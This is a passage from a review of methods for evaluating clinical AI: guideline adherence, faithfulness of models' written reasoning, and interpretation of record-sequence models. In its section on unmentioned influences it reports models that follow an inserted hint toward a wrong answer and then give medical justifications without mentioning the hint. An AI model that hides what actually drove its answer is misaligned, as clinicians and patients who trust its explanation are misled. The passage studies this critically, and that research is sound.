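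Checking decisions against guidelines is reliable only if the times in the patient records are accurate. In a study of hospital care for COVID-19, *Improving Hospital Process Management through Process Mining* (2026), patients' records satisfied core rules such as triage before discharge from the emergency room. The deviations were mostly missing emergency visits and impossible timestamps, such as monitoring that seemed to begin minutes before the patient arrived.

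The closest equivalent for AI is ClinTraj, presented in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* by Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind MEGA-CDP. ClinTraj replays real hospital admissions one day at a time. At each checkpoint, a model receives only its earlier decisions and the results available by then, and chooses tests, treatments and whether to discharge the patient. Graders use physician-written criteria for each disease rather than a formal guideline pathway. They accept defensible alternatives and count an omission only if the model fails to act within a set window.

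The main analysis of 96 cardiology admissions at a Chinese hospital covered GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-3-27B, MedGemma-27B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B. In 55.2% of the cases where a model reached an acceptable final diagnosis, it had made at least one earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a fairly recent model, was lower but still 35.2%. The most common failure was omitting an urgent action.

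These rates depend heavily on who judges harm. In a pilot, ten annotators with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 errors and barely agreed on which were potentially harmful (kappa 0.16). The replay also can't show what would have happened if the hospital had followed the model's advice. For example, it has no result to return if the model orders a test that the real doctors never ordered.

*ObGynLongBench* (2026) combines formal guideline rules with long patient records in obstetrics and gynaecology, and hides from the model everything recorded after each decision. Models that failed at one decision point were more likely to fail at a later one for the same patient. This may be because an early misunderstanding persists, or because some patients' cases are harder.

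### When the guideline is a poor standard

Checking a model's decision requires knowing which guideline applies, and that can depend on the year. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) gives the example of converting a dose of methadone, an opioid, into an equivalent dose of morphine. Older US guidance used a multiplier of 12 for daily doses above 60 mg, while current guidance uses 4.7. A daily dose of 80 mg therefore converts to 960 mg of morphine under the older guidance and 376 mg under the current guidance. Some US states still seem to use the older rule.

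Guidelines also differ by country, so a checker using the wrong country's edition would mark good local care as an error. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 731 pairs of scenarios for which the US and international editions of *BMJ Best Practice* differ. The seven Gemini models scored 11.1 points higher on average on the US versions. Giving the models the correct edition roughly halved the gap, and giving them the wrong one lowered scores for both regions.

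Decisions are hardest to check against guidelines when a patient has several diseases, because most guidelines address one disease at a time. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) converted 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs that also protect the kidneys, into logical rules. They then used software to find pairs of rules that could give the same patient opposite advice. About nine in ten conflicts arose only where two conditions overlapped. For example, patients with kidney disease should take the drug and patients with low blood pressure should avoid it, but some patients have both. The software counts any overlap that is logically possible, so the 2,442 overlapping pairs it found don't measure how often real patients face a conflict. GPT-5 was poor at spotting the conflicts. Its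 F1 score, which penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms, was 0.30 out of 1.

Good doctors also depart from guidelines on purpose. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate medical AI, notes that a departure is not in itself malpractice and cites a doctor who successfully treated a heart patient by reducing the number of pills. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that nine primary care physicians gave fully acceptable answers in only 50.5% of 200 scenarios, but major deviations were rare, at 2.0%. Many scenarios were outside the physicians' usual work, and doctors tend to write down the most important next steps rather than everything a guideline mentions. A model can easily list every test, and a score that counts omissions rewards it for doing so.

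### Separating justified from unjustified departures

MEGA-CDP can't test whether a model knows when a patient's circumstances justify departing from the pathway, because its cases contain only the facts on the pathway. The four-point scale that Bergamaschi and colleagues use is more flexible, since it gives full marks for an appropriate alternative, such as an equivalent drug from the same class, but it doesn't test this either.

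Paired cases could test this. A tester would keep the fast-growing nodule and its dates the same, and change only the rest of the record:

| Patient | Sound judgement | Too rigid | Unaware of the guideline | Too ready to depart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 60-year-old | Investigate | Investigate | Wait | Investigate |
| Severe heart failure, has declined biopsy and surgery | Discuss leaving it alone | Investigate | Wait | Wait |
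| Healthy apart from an old ankle fracture | Investigate | Investigate | Wait | Wait |

No single case distinguishes all four patterns. The third patient tests whether a model ignores the guideline whenever a case includes any extra detail.

Before the test, clinicians would need to agree which facts justify a departure from the guideline, such as a drug allergy, a conflicting disease or the patient's refusal. The model would have to state each decision, including a decision to do nothing, and give its reason. The tester would check that the reason was in the record at the time of the decision. Several clinicians could then rate the departures without knowing which model made them.

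## Does the evidence, or the written reasoning, actually drive the answer?

A model can give a reason that is in the record, fits the guideline and satisfies a clinician, and still have reached its answer in some other way. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Reading the explanation can't establish this, so researchers change some of the evidence or the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Nobody did this for the events that Traj-CoA cited. In most of these experiments, models kept their answers when researchers removed a finding the models had cited as a reason. This is weaker evidence against the models than it may seem, because a careful clinician would also score low on some of the tests.

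### Why a convincing explanation is weak evidence

Language models learn from human writing, including many good medical explanations, so they can produce a textbook justification for almost any answer, even a wrong one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple example from outside medicine. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found that it relied partly on something like a memorised lookup table. Asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but leaves out the lookup table.

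Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful explanation:

- **Relevance:** each stated step matters, so replacing one with its opposite should affect the answer.
- **Dependence:** the answer rests on the stated steps and not on some hidden motive.
- **Completeness:** the explanation includes every factor that was important in producing the answer.
- **Soundness:** the steps meet accepted standards of reasoning. This condition is looser than the others, because a model can reason badly and describe its bad reasoning accurately.

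A clinician who reads an explanation can judge whether it is sound, but has little way of checking the other three conditions. Many researchers skip those checks. Of 35 medical AI papers that used chain of thought, 14 made claims that depended on the text being a true account of the model's reasoning. (GPT-4o did the classifying from excerpts, so the count is approximate.)

Patients are in a worse position than clinicians to judge an AI system's answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate AI answers to 30 health questions taken from an online forum. The physicians rated accuracy at 4.03 out of 5 for ChatGPT-5 and 3.65 for Claude 4.1 Opus. The laypeople found the two about equally trustworthy, at 3.98 and 3.91.

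### Where to make the edit

Suppose a doctor asks whether the invented patient with diabetes should restart metformin. The model advises against it because the kidney filtration rate was 27 in June 2023. A tester could make an evidence edit in any of three places:

- **The written reasoning:** change "27" to "72" in the model's explanation and have the model continue from there to an answer.
- **The question:** if the doctor's question itself mentions the result, change or delete it there and ask again.
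- **The dated record:** change the June result to 72, or move its date back ten years, and ask again.

Results from editing the written reasoning are the hardest to interpret. If the model still advises against metformin after the edit, its answer may not depend on the written reasoning, or it may have used the record to correct the mistake, as a doctor would want. If its advice changes, it may just be following whatever text it is given. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), which covers medical models that read images, argues that earlier tests of this type did not control for that possibility.

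Tests that edit the question or the record need two comparisons. One is an irrelevant edit, such as a changed shoe size. The other is a rerun with no edit, because many models answer the same question differently on different runs. Even with both comparisons, a changed answer shows only that the edited fact had some influence. Jiang and colleagues point out that it doesn't prove the original explanation faithful.

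### Removing one cited finding at a time

Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best models of 2025 but have since been surpassed. They used 100 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the model gave up to five reasoning steps and had to support each one with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with "REDACTED" and asked the question again. They counted a step as causal if redacting its quotation changed the answer.

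Only 10% of ChatGPT-5's steps, 11% of Gemini's and 12% of Claude's were causal by this definition. The experiment redacts evidence from the question, and the model writes a new explanation each time. This tests whether the model needed the evidence it quoted, not whether the written reasoning drove the answer, although the paper describes it as removing steps from the chain of thought.

Redundant evidence makes the 10% figure hard to interpret. In the paper's example, a baby boy has repeated bacterial infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, and the answer is a rare inherited disease called Chediak-Higashi syndrome. The software redacts "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentions hospital stays for bacterial infections, so the model loses hardly any information. Even if the software had removed every mention of infection, the hair and the blood cells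 would still have pointed to the same answer.

The same thing happens whenever two findings are each enough to support a conclusion. Suppose the diabetes patient's record contains both the filtration rate of 27 and a kidney specialist's diagnosis of advanced kidney disease. A model that cites both as reasons to avoid metformin would probably give the same advice if either one were removed. Both steps would then count as non-causal, even though removing both would leave no reason to avoid metformin. Jiang and colleagues make the general objection that redacting single steps can't distinguish an unnecessary step from a redundant one.

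Good clinical reasoning often relies on several findings that agree, so a doctor who took the same test might also keep most answers after losing one finding. Afolabi and colleagues didn't give the redacted questions to clinicians, so it is unclear whether 10% is low. They acknowledge that removing single steps can't capture how steps interact. Removing combinations of steps would help, and it is practical because five steps have only 31 possible combinations.

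Another option is to edit every mention of a fact at once. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) allows several changes per edit when a case repeats a fact or contains a statement that would contradict the new version. This would have covered the second mention of the baby's infections, but not the silver hair.

In Afolabi and colleagues' study, removing evidence lowered accuracy for all three models, from 92% to 90% for ChatGPT-5, 86% to 78% for Claude and 89% to 84% for Gemini. But they also conclude that removing evidence helped the models more often than it harmed them, and see this as a sign of unfaithful explanations. This conclusion mistakenly compares percentages of groups of very different sizes. On average, removing evidence corrected 31% of ChatGPT-5's 8 wrong answers and spoiled 5% of its 92 right ones, so the model gained about 2.5 correct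 answers and lost about 4.6.

### Influences that models don't mention

Another experiment in the same study gives better evidence of unfaithful explanations. The researchers added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy fell to between 13% and 26%. Claude mentioned the added line in about half of its explanations. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned it, and gave medical reasons for the wrong answer.

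The hint changed the answers, so redundancy can't explain this result. The explanations left the hint out and therefore fail the completeness condition. A program searched the explanations for phrases such as "based on the hint", so it may have missed subtle acknowledgements. Models may also have taken the hint as an instruction from the examiner, which would make following it more reasonable but wouldn't excuse failing to mention it.

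The nearest equivalent in a patient's record is a wrong diagnosis that later notes keep repeating. A model might adopt the diagnosis because it appears so often, then justify it with the patient's symptoms. To test for this, one could plant a wrong diagnosis in an old note and check whether the model adopts it and, if so, whether its reasoning cites the note.

### A concept-removal score

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar removal test on 150 MedQA questions and six models. Each model named five clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers removed the concepts from the question one at a time and calculated a score:

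causal faithfulness score = concepts whose removal changed the answer / concepts cited

The average score was 0.233, or fewer than 1.2 concepts out of five. Incorrect answers scored higher than correct ones (0.398 against 0.212), which Bolla and colleagues call the "correctness paradox". They suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and generate the justification afterwards.

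There is a simpler explanation. A model that gets a question wrong is often unsure of the answer, so almost any disturbance may change it, including the randomness built into how models generate text. The researchers measured this randomness in a separate experiment, by asking each question ten times without removing anything. The table compares the two results:

| Model | Answer changed after removing a concept | Repeat answers that differed from the usual one |
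|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 17% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 9% |

Removal clearly affected the answers from MedGemma and DeepSeek, but it changed OpenBioLLM's answer about as often as asking the same question again would. This comparison is rough because the removal test may have run the models with less randomness. Even so, a score like this should always come with a baseline showing how often the answer changes when nothing is edited.

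The paper's worked example raises the same doubt. GPT-4o-mini answers a question about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, and two of its five concepts are DiGeorge syndrome (a genetic disorder) and hypoparathyroidism. The model inferred both, and neither is mentioned in the printed case, so there was apparently nothing to remove from the case. Both still count as causal because the answer changed.

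Redundancy lowers the score and randomness raises it, so 0.233 isn't a good estimate of how much of a model's stated reasoning affects its answer. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that the score could be too high or too low. All six models are also far behind the strongest ones of late 2026.

### Does the explanation keep up with the question?

The tests described above looked only at the answer. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, also checked whether the model's explanation took account of an edit to the question. One of their questions asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide. They then changed "acute" to "chronic", which makes it a different illness. The model wrote in its new explanation that mountain sickness is "also known as acute mountain sickness", and it chose acetazolamide again.

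The audit tested 14 models on questions from four medical benchmarks. Eleven were open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, such as Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-14B and the medical model Med42-8B. The others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. For the main analysis, the researchers changed a patient's age or sex, negated a finding ("reports fever" became "does not report fever") or reversed a word such as "mild". They then sorted 10,615 results from the 11 open models into four cells. They left out the other three models because they had saved only those models' answers.

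| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Explanation did not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues focus on the 72.9%, which they call the chain-decoupling rate. It ranged from 25.6% for Meditron-7B to 95.9% for BioMistral-7B. The overall figure changed little with how they detected a mention. A simple word match gave 72.9%, and a language model that judged the meaning gave 74.3%.

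It is less clear what the rate implies about faithfulness. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and for 98.5% of them neither thought that the right answer had clearly changed. Keeping the same answer was therefore usually acceptable, and the explanation may not have needed to mention the edit. If a question asks which antibiotic treats a certain infection and the patient's age is changed from 40 to 75, a doctor could reasonably give the same answer for the same reasons without mentioning age. By the standard of Barez and colleagues, a faithful explanation must include what was important to the answer, so it can leave out a fact that made no difference.

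The 72.9% therefore includes both real failures and good responses. The mountain sickness case is a real failure because the explanation contains the original word, which was no longer in the question. The researchers could have counted such cases separately. They could also have checked how often the explanations mentioned the original word before it was changed, since a model that rarely mentions a patient's age wouldn't be expected to start when the age changes.

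The 16.6% is better evidence of unfaithfulness. The open models ran without randomness, so an identical question would normally have produced an identical answer. The edit must therefore have caused the change, but the explanation didn't mention it. Meditron-7B accounts for much of this (52.5% of its results were in this cell), but the average for the other ten models is still 13%. Of 75 changed answers that the clinicians reviewed, both judged 13.3% to be harmful to patients.

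### Time as an irrelevant detail

Xu and colleagues divide their edits into those that should change a faithful explanation and those that should make no difference. They put changes to time phrases in the second group, such as replacing "two weeks" with "two years" or "yesterday" with "last year". If the answer changes after such an edit, they count it against the model.

For patient trajectories, a change in timing should often change the answer. A cough that has lasted two weeks is usually caused by an infection, while one that has lasted two years suggests asthma, chronic lung disease or a drug side effect. The right advice for the growing nodule also depends on the time between its scans. A model that responded correctly to these changes would look unstable in the audit.

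Xu and colleagues concede that a change in timescale sometimes matters to the decision. This hardly affected their results, because only about 1% of the questions contained a time phrase that the software could edit. For the same reason, their audit, the largest of medical chain of thought, provides almost no evidence about reasoning over time.

### Damaging the written reasoning

Xu and colleagues also edited the models' explanations. They cut an explanation short, deleted a step, changed a number, added an irrelevant sentence or swapped two steps, and then had the model continue to an answer. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original accuracy.

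This suggests that the models didn't need their explanations to be intact. However, they still had the question, so they could have worked out the answer again. The edits were also mild. The number to change was chosen at random, and the added sentences included a reminder about the order of operations in arithmetic. None of the edits put a false medical statement into the explanation, such as "the patient has normal kidneys", so the test can't show whether a model would detect one.

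In another test, nine of the open models answered questions with and without a chain of thought. Writing one barely changed the typical model's score (a median loss of 0.4 points), but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 12.1 points. Many exam questions mainly require recalling a fact, which a model can do without written reasoning. Written reasoning is more likely to contribute to the answer when a problem takes several steps, such as calculating the doubling time of a nodule.

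Xu and colleagues call an explanation "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer. They note that a decorative explanation isn't necessarily misleading and can still help a reader check the answer.

### Pairs of similar patients

Most of those edits did not change the correct answer. For *MamaBench*, Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026) instead wrote 217 pairs of cases about mothers, babies and children, in which a few changed details lead to a different diagnosis. The changes include new symptoms, greater severity, other risk factors, additional illnesses and different timing. A model that uses these details should get both cases right.

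The main measure, the Bias Trap Rate, is the share of pairs in which the model gets the second case wrong after getting the first right:

| Model | First case right | Bias Trap Rate | Both cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 25.8% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 25.6% | 57.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.0% | 40.0% | 45.6% |
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 50.4% | 27.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are fairly recent, though no longer among the best models. A method that searched medical references for each detail of the case reduced Claude's Bias Trap Rate to 20.3%.

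Adewuyi and colleagues interpret these failures as "diagnostic fixation", in which a model sticks to its first diagnosis after the evidence has changed. But the rate counts any wrong answer to the second case, even one that differs from the first diagnosis. The model also saw each case separately, so it had no earlier diagnosis to stick to. At most, it could have favoured the same familiar diagnosis both times.

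The paper's detailed counts for GPT-4o, which used the same search method, allow a simple check:

| | Second case right | Second case wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First case right | 107 | 60 |
| First case wrong | 32 | 18 |

GPT-4o got the second case wrong about equally often whether it had the first one right (60 of 167 pairs, 35.9%) or wrong (18 of 50, 36.0%). So for this model, the Bias Trap Rate is just the error rate on the second cases, which seem to be harder. To measure fixation, the researchers would need to count how often the wrong answer to the second case was the correct answer to the first.

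The pairs are still useful because getting both cases right is a stricter standard than getting one right. By that standard, GPT-5.4 could tell the two patients apart only 57.6% of the time. Separate results for the pairs that differ in timing would be especially relevant to patient trajectories.

### Editing a dated intensive-care record

The most direct test on dated records is *CLIR-BENCH*, for which Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 6,600 multiple-choice questions about 500 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV. Each record contains treatments and timed measurements, such as heart rate, blood pressure and creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function). Some measurements are frequent, while others appear only a few times in several days. The questions cover 11 tasks, including finding a value at a particular moment, describing a trend, judging the response to a treatment and predicting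 the next measurement.

Every question is linked to the entries that determine its answer, so the researchers could give a model the question in four ways:

- with the full record
- with no record at all
- with only the decisive entries
- with everything except the decisive entries

Comparing the results gives two measures:

sufficiency = accuracy with only the decisive entries − accuracy with no record

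necessity = accuracy with the full record − accuracy without the decisive entries

A model that relies on the right evidence should do much better with the decisive entries than with nothing, and much worse when those entries are missing. Most groups of models showed little difference in either comparison. The exception was the Qwen3.5 models on the summary task, where the decisive entries clearly helped.

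Overall accuracy was also poor. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. These are some of the results with the full record, in percent:

| Model | All tasks | Value at a given moment | Trend | Summary | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 50.2 | 63.3 | 35.0 | 93.3 | 6.7 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 49.1 | 56.7 | 26.7 | 58.3 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.3 | 43.3 | 25.0 | 91.7 | 10.0 |
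| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.9 | 36.7 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25.0 | 27.5 | 12.3 | 74.0 | 43.3 |

The best score was 50.15%, from GPT-5.4 mini, a small model well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Its task scores are all multiples of one-sixtieth, so it apparently answered only 60 questions per task, and its lead over Kimi is too small to matter. Some scores are so far below 25% that guessing can't explain them. The wrong options may have been unusually tempting, or the scoring software may have failed to read some responses. A perfect score isn't realistic, because nobody can reliably predict a patient's next breathing rate.

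Models often cited the wrong evidence even when they answered correctly. Nie and colleagues asked models to name the entries they had relied on, and counted an answer as faithful only if it was correct and the cited entries overlapped well with the decisive ones. Far fewer answers were faithful than were correct.

The researchers then edited the decisive entries so that a different option became correct. They report that answers changed as they should in under 1.2% of cases: 0.94% for Qwen3.5, 1.12% for Qwen3.6, 0.31% for ITFormer (a model built for time series) and 1.14% for two forecasting models. They conclude that current models' answers don't depend on the patient's own data.

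That conclusion is too broad, because this test covered only models that scored between 24% and 27% overall, which is no better than guessing. Since these models had not used the evidence, they could hardly have reacted when it changed. The reported results leave out GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi, which answered about half of the questions correctly.

Most of these models scored close to 25% for stability after irrelevant edits, the same as guessing, which supports this reading. We would expect both results from a model that ignores the record and picks the same option before and after an edit. It would be right both times about a quarter of the time when the edit was irrelevant, and when an edit changed the correct answer, it would almost never move from the old one to the new one.

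Some of the smaller experiments show more about how the model uses time. Shuffling the entries while leaving each timestamp attached lowered Qwen3.6's accuracy by 5.5 points. This shouldn't affect a reader who uses the timestamps, so the model seems to have relied partly on the order of the lines. Removing the timestamps lowered its accuracy by 3.2 points. When the researchers deleted some entries but kept all the decisive ones, Qwen3.6 changed its answer in 32.2% of cases.

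### A small model that did respond to the evidence

In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) had more success with edits to intensive-care records, although their main model, Qwen3-8B, is also small and old. They gave it successive snapshots of a patient's condition and asked for the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They then edited the latest breathing measurements to make them better or worse.

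Estimates usually moved in the right direction. Worse measurements raised the estimated risk in at least 97% of cases, by 16 points on average for a slight change and 45 for a large one. Better measurements lowered it in 87–92% of cases. Neutral additions had no effect, and repeating known information moved the estimate by less than one point on average. So small models can respond to evidence in a record, at least when the test gives them the relevant measurements directly. In CLIR-Bench, they first had to find those measurements in a long series.

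Editing the evidence can show that a fact influences a model's answer, but not that the answer is useful. This model responded to the edits, yet its AUROC on the unedited records was 0.545, barely better than guessing. It had learned that poor breathing measurements mean higher risk, but not how to tell which patients would need a ventilator.

Zeng and Zhang also showed that written text can influence a model too much. They kept the patient's measurements the same and changed only the earlier risk estimate given to the model. Raising it from 10% to 90% increased the model's new estimate by 26.2 points. When the model received its own earlier estimate, its error grew in 46.2% of cases and shrank in 30.3%. Average error also rose in the other seven models they tested, which had up to 32 billion parameters. In any system that passes its own summaries or scores forward, an early mistake may therefore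 affect every later judgement.

### Which results would change with stronger models or longer records?

Near-chance results are the least likely to carry over to stronger models. The CLIR-Bench editing test is weak evidence even about GPT-5.4 mini, let alone the best models of late 2026. Some older weaknesses have already faded. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 lost up to 36% in accuracy when every example in the prompt had its correct answer in the same position. When Afolabi and colleagues tried a similar trick on the 2025 models, the models wrongly chose the favoured position only 1–2% of the time.

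The finding that a chain of thought adds nothing may not hold either. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) used the MamaBench pairs to test a medical version of Gemma 4 31B, which is larger and newer than any open model in the audit by Xu and colleagues. It got both cases right in 53.5% of pairs without written reasoning and 63.6% with it. But when reasoning, the model often ran out of space before giving a final answer and had to be prompted to finish. Counting those responses as wrong would have lowered the score with reasoning to 45.2% and made reasoning seem harmful. Of the 94 unfinished responses, 75 already contained a clear diagnosis, and 67 of those diagnoses matched the model's eventual answer.

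Better models could well still omit some of what influences their answers, since higher accuracy doesn't necessarily make a model's stated reasons more complete. Claude 4.1 Opus acknowledged the misleading hint far more often than ChatGPT-5 did, but followed it slightly more often.

Redundancy is a much bigger problem in longer records. Real notes repeat so much that deleting one mention of a finding may leave dozens of others, in which case a faithful model would keep its answer and look unfaithful. Changing a fact consistently is also harder. If a tester raises the diabetes patient's filtration rate from 27 to 72, the record still shows that the doctor stopped metformin two days later, and a careful model might reasonably treat the new number as a mistake.

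Jiang and colleagues found no clinical test of faithfulness for free-text reasoning over long records. A good first test would change one scan date in the growing nodule case, update every mention of it, and check both the model's explanation and its advice. An explanation that still gave the old interval after the advice changed would be unfaithful. If the explanation gave the new interval but the advice stayed the same, the model would have read the date without using it.

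## How can reasoning be checked in models that write no explanation?

Researchers have to infer the reasoning of sequence models such as Delphi-2M and Curiosity-0826-4B from simulated futures, the past events that shift the predictions, and how the predictions change when a treatment is changed. These methods are fairly good at showing when a model relies on quirks of the record, but much worse at showing that it has learned what a treatment does, because no record shows what would have happened to the same patient without the treatment.

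### From 60 simulated readmissions to a 60% risk

A generative record model gives every possible next event a probability. Software draws one event at random, adds it to the patient's history and repeats the process until the simulation covers the required period. A whole future therefore has the probability

P(e₁, …, e_T | history) = P(e₁ | history) × P(e₂ | history, e₁) × … × P(e_T | history, e₁, …, e_{T−1})

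Because the draws are random, the same patient history can lead to many simulated futures. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026), 60 of a patient's 100 simulated futures include a readmission, so the estimated risk is 60%. This estimate is calibrated if about 60% of the real patients who receive it are readmitted.

A risk estimated from 100 simulated futures can be wrong because 100 is a small number. Another 100 futures for the same patient could easily contain 52 readmissions or 68. The problem is worse for rare events. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (Solo, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) considers an outcome that affects one patient in 10,000. For a patient with ten times that risk, there is still about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) that none of 100 futures would contain the event, and the higher risk would go undetected.

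REACH uses the probabilities that simple counting discards. It prevents the event from occurring in the simulation but records how likely the event would have been at each step. If those probabilities are 1%, 2% and 3% in one simulated future, the risk for that future is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97), or 5.9%. REACH then averages the risk over all the simulated futures. For the rarest outcomes, REACH and a related method matched the accuracy of 100 ordinary simulations with less than one-eightieth of the generated text.

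Reducing noise in the estimate only brings it closer to the model's own probability, which may be wrong, for example if the hospital's patients differ from those in the training data or care has since changed. Simulated time can also run at the wrong speed. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) found in *FlatASCEND* that their model's simulated outpatient histories covered a median of 10 days, compared with 154 days for the real ones. A three-month risk calculated from such simulations could miss most of the three months.

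Calibration therefore has to be measured, but Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) note in *FoMoH* that most benchmarks for these models measure only AUROC. Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026) tested calibration in *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* by running 256 seven-day simulations from each of 103,579 points in the hospital stays of 7,907 Tokyo patients. For all eight outcomes, including death and transfusion, the ratio of real to predicted events was close to 1. So simulated frequencies can be well calibrated, at least in the hospital that supplied the training data.

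Even perfect calibration says little about reasoning. A model that gave every patient the average risk would be calibrated too.

### Which past events moved the prediction?

Many record models are transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. Their attention weights set how strongly each earlier event feeds into the current calculation. In one example from Akagi and colleagues, a model generating a haemoglobin result for a 43-year-old woman put high attention on her age and sex. It predicted fairly low values, which fits the effect of menstrual blood loss. But a high weight doesn't show in which direction an event pushed the prediction, or whether it changed the prediction at all. Changing the patient's sex and rerunning the model would be a better test.

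Attribution scores measure how much each event affects the model's output. The best-known kind, SHAP, averages the change in a prediction when an event is added to different subsets of the patient's other events. This helps with redundant evidence, such as the diabetes patient's low filtration rate and a specialist's diagnosis of kidney disease. Suppose a model puts the risk of dialysis at 2% with neither entry and at 10% with either or both. Each entry adds 8 percentage points when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, so SHAP gives each the average, 4 points. Deleting one entry at a time would make both look irrelevant, because the other would keep the risk at 10%.

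In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) applied SHAP to Delphi-2M, a 2.2-million-parameter model trained on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study. For one person, a series of digestive diseases raised the predicted rate of pancreatic cancer 19-fold. SHAP also showed that a cancer diagnosis raised predicted mortality for years, while the effect of septicaemia (blood poisoning) dropped sharply. A standard survival analysis of the data showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that the model uses the time since a diagnosis rather than treating the history as an unordered list.

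Other results follow clinical logic less closely. The influence of one disease on another was often about as large as the influence in the opposite direction. Diabetes damages the retina, but retinal damage doesn't cause diabetes, so similar scores in both directions suggest that the model has mainly learned which diagnoses occur together.

The model had also learned where the data came from. UK Biobank combines hospital records, family doctors' records and patients' own reports, and some participants lack one or more of these sources. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, Delphi-2M predicted rates about ten times higher in people who already had another hospital entry. For septicaemia, which hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases, the predicted rate was eight times higher. Part of this difference is real because people with hospital records are often sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues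 conclude that some is an artefact of missing data. The model was still well calibrated, and accuracy scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

Removing past events also shows how much the history contributes to accuracy overall. In the first simulated year, about 17% of Delphi-2M's diagnoses were correct, compared with 12–13% for predictions from age and sex alone. Removing a single event can create an implausible record, such as a patient who receives chemotherapy but has no cancer. Deleting a test can also add information, because a record without kidney tests usually suggests that no doctor was worried about the kidneys.

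*TRAIL-UKB* (2026) examines the internal state of a small disease-history model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the 256 numbers in that state into 4,096 features, only some of which are active at a time. If a feature is active mainly in patients with worsening kidney disease, the model has represented something like that concept. To show that a prediction depends on the feature, researchers would still have to switch it off and check whether the prediction changes.

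### Simulated courses that could not happen

Some errors in a simulated future are obvious without any knowledge of the model. For example, a man might become pregnant, a surgeon might remove the same appendix twice, or a patient might have a blood test a week after dying. Software could count such errors, but it should run the same count on real records, which also contain wrong codes and dates. A low count would show that the simulations rarely break basic constraints, but not that the simulated courses are likely or that the model produces them for the right reasons.

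Overall realism is an even weaker test. Sainsbury and colleagues compared FlatASCEND with a crude program that chooses each event based only on the previous one, and so uses almost no information about the patient. On intensive-care data, both scored 0.989 out of 1 for reproducing the range of real events. On outpatient data, the crude program scored higher, at 0.973 to FlatASCEND's 0.857.

Testers can create impossible patients when they edit records. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention Granularity Matters*, examined 945,707 hours of intensive care and found groups of entries that always appear together, including 20 settings and readings from the dialysis circuit. Changing only one entry in a group can produce a record of an hour that has never occurred, and the model may treat the change as noise.

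They then edited patient records at 1,019 moments when doctors started mechanical ventilation. Copying a full set of ventilator settings from a similar real patient moved the model's prediction more than copying any single setting did. For the oxygen setting, the average shift was 0.031 when it was copied alone and 0.049 when it was copied with the full set. A tester who changes one setting and sees little response could therefore wrongly conclude that treatment doesn't affect the model's prediction. The researchers acknowledge that the larger response isn't necessarily the correct one.

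### Errors that build up over a hospital stay

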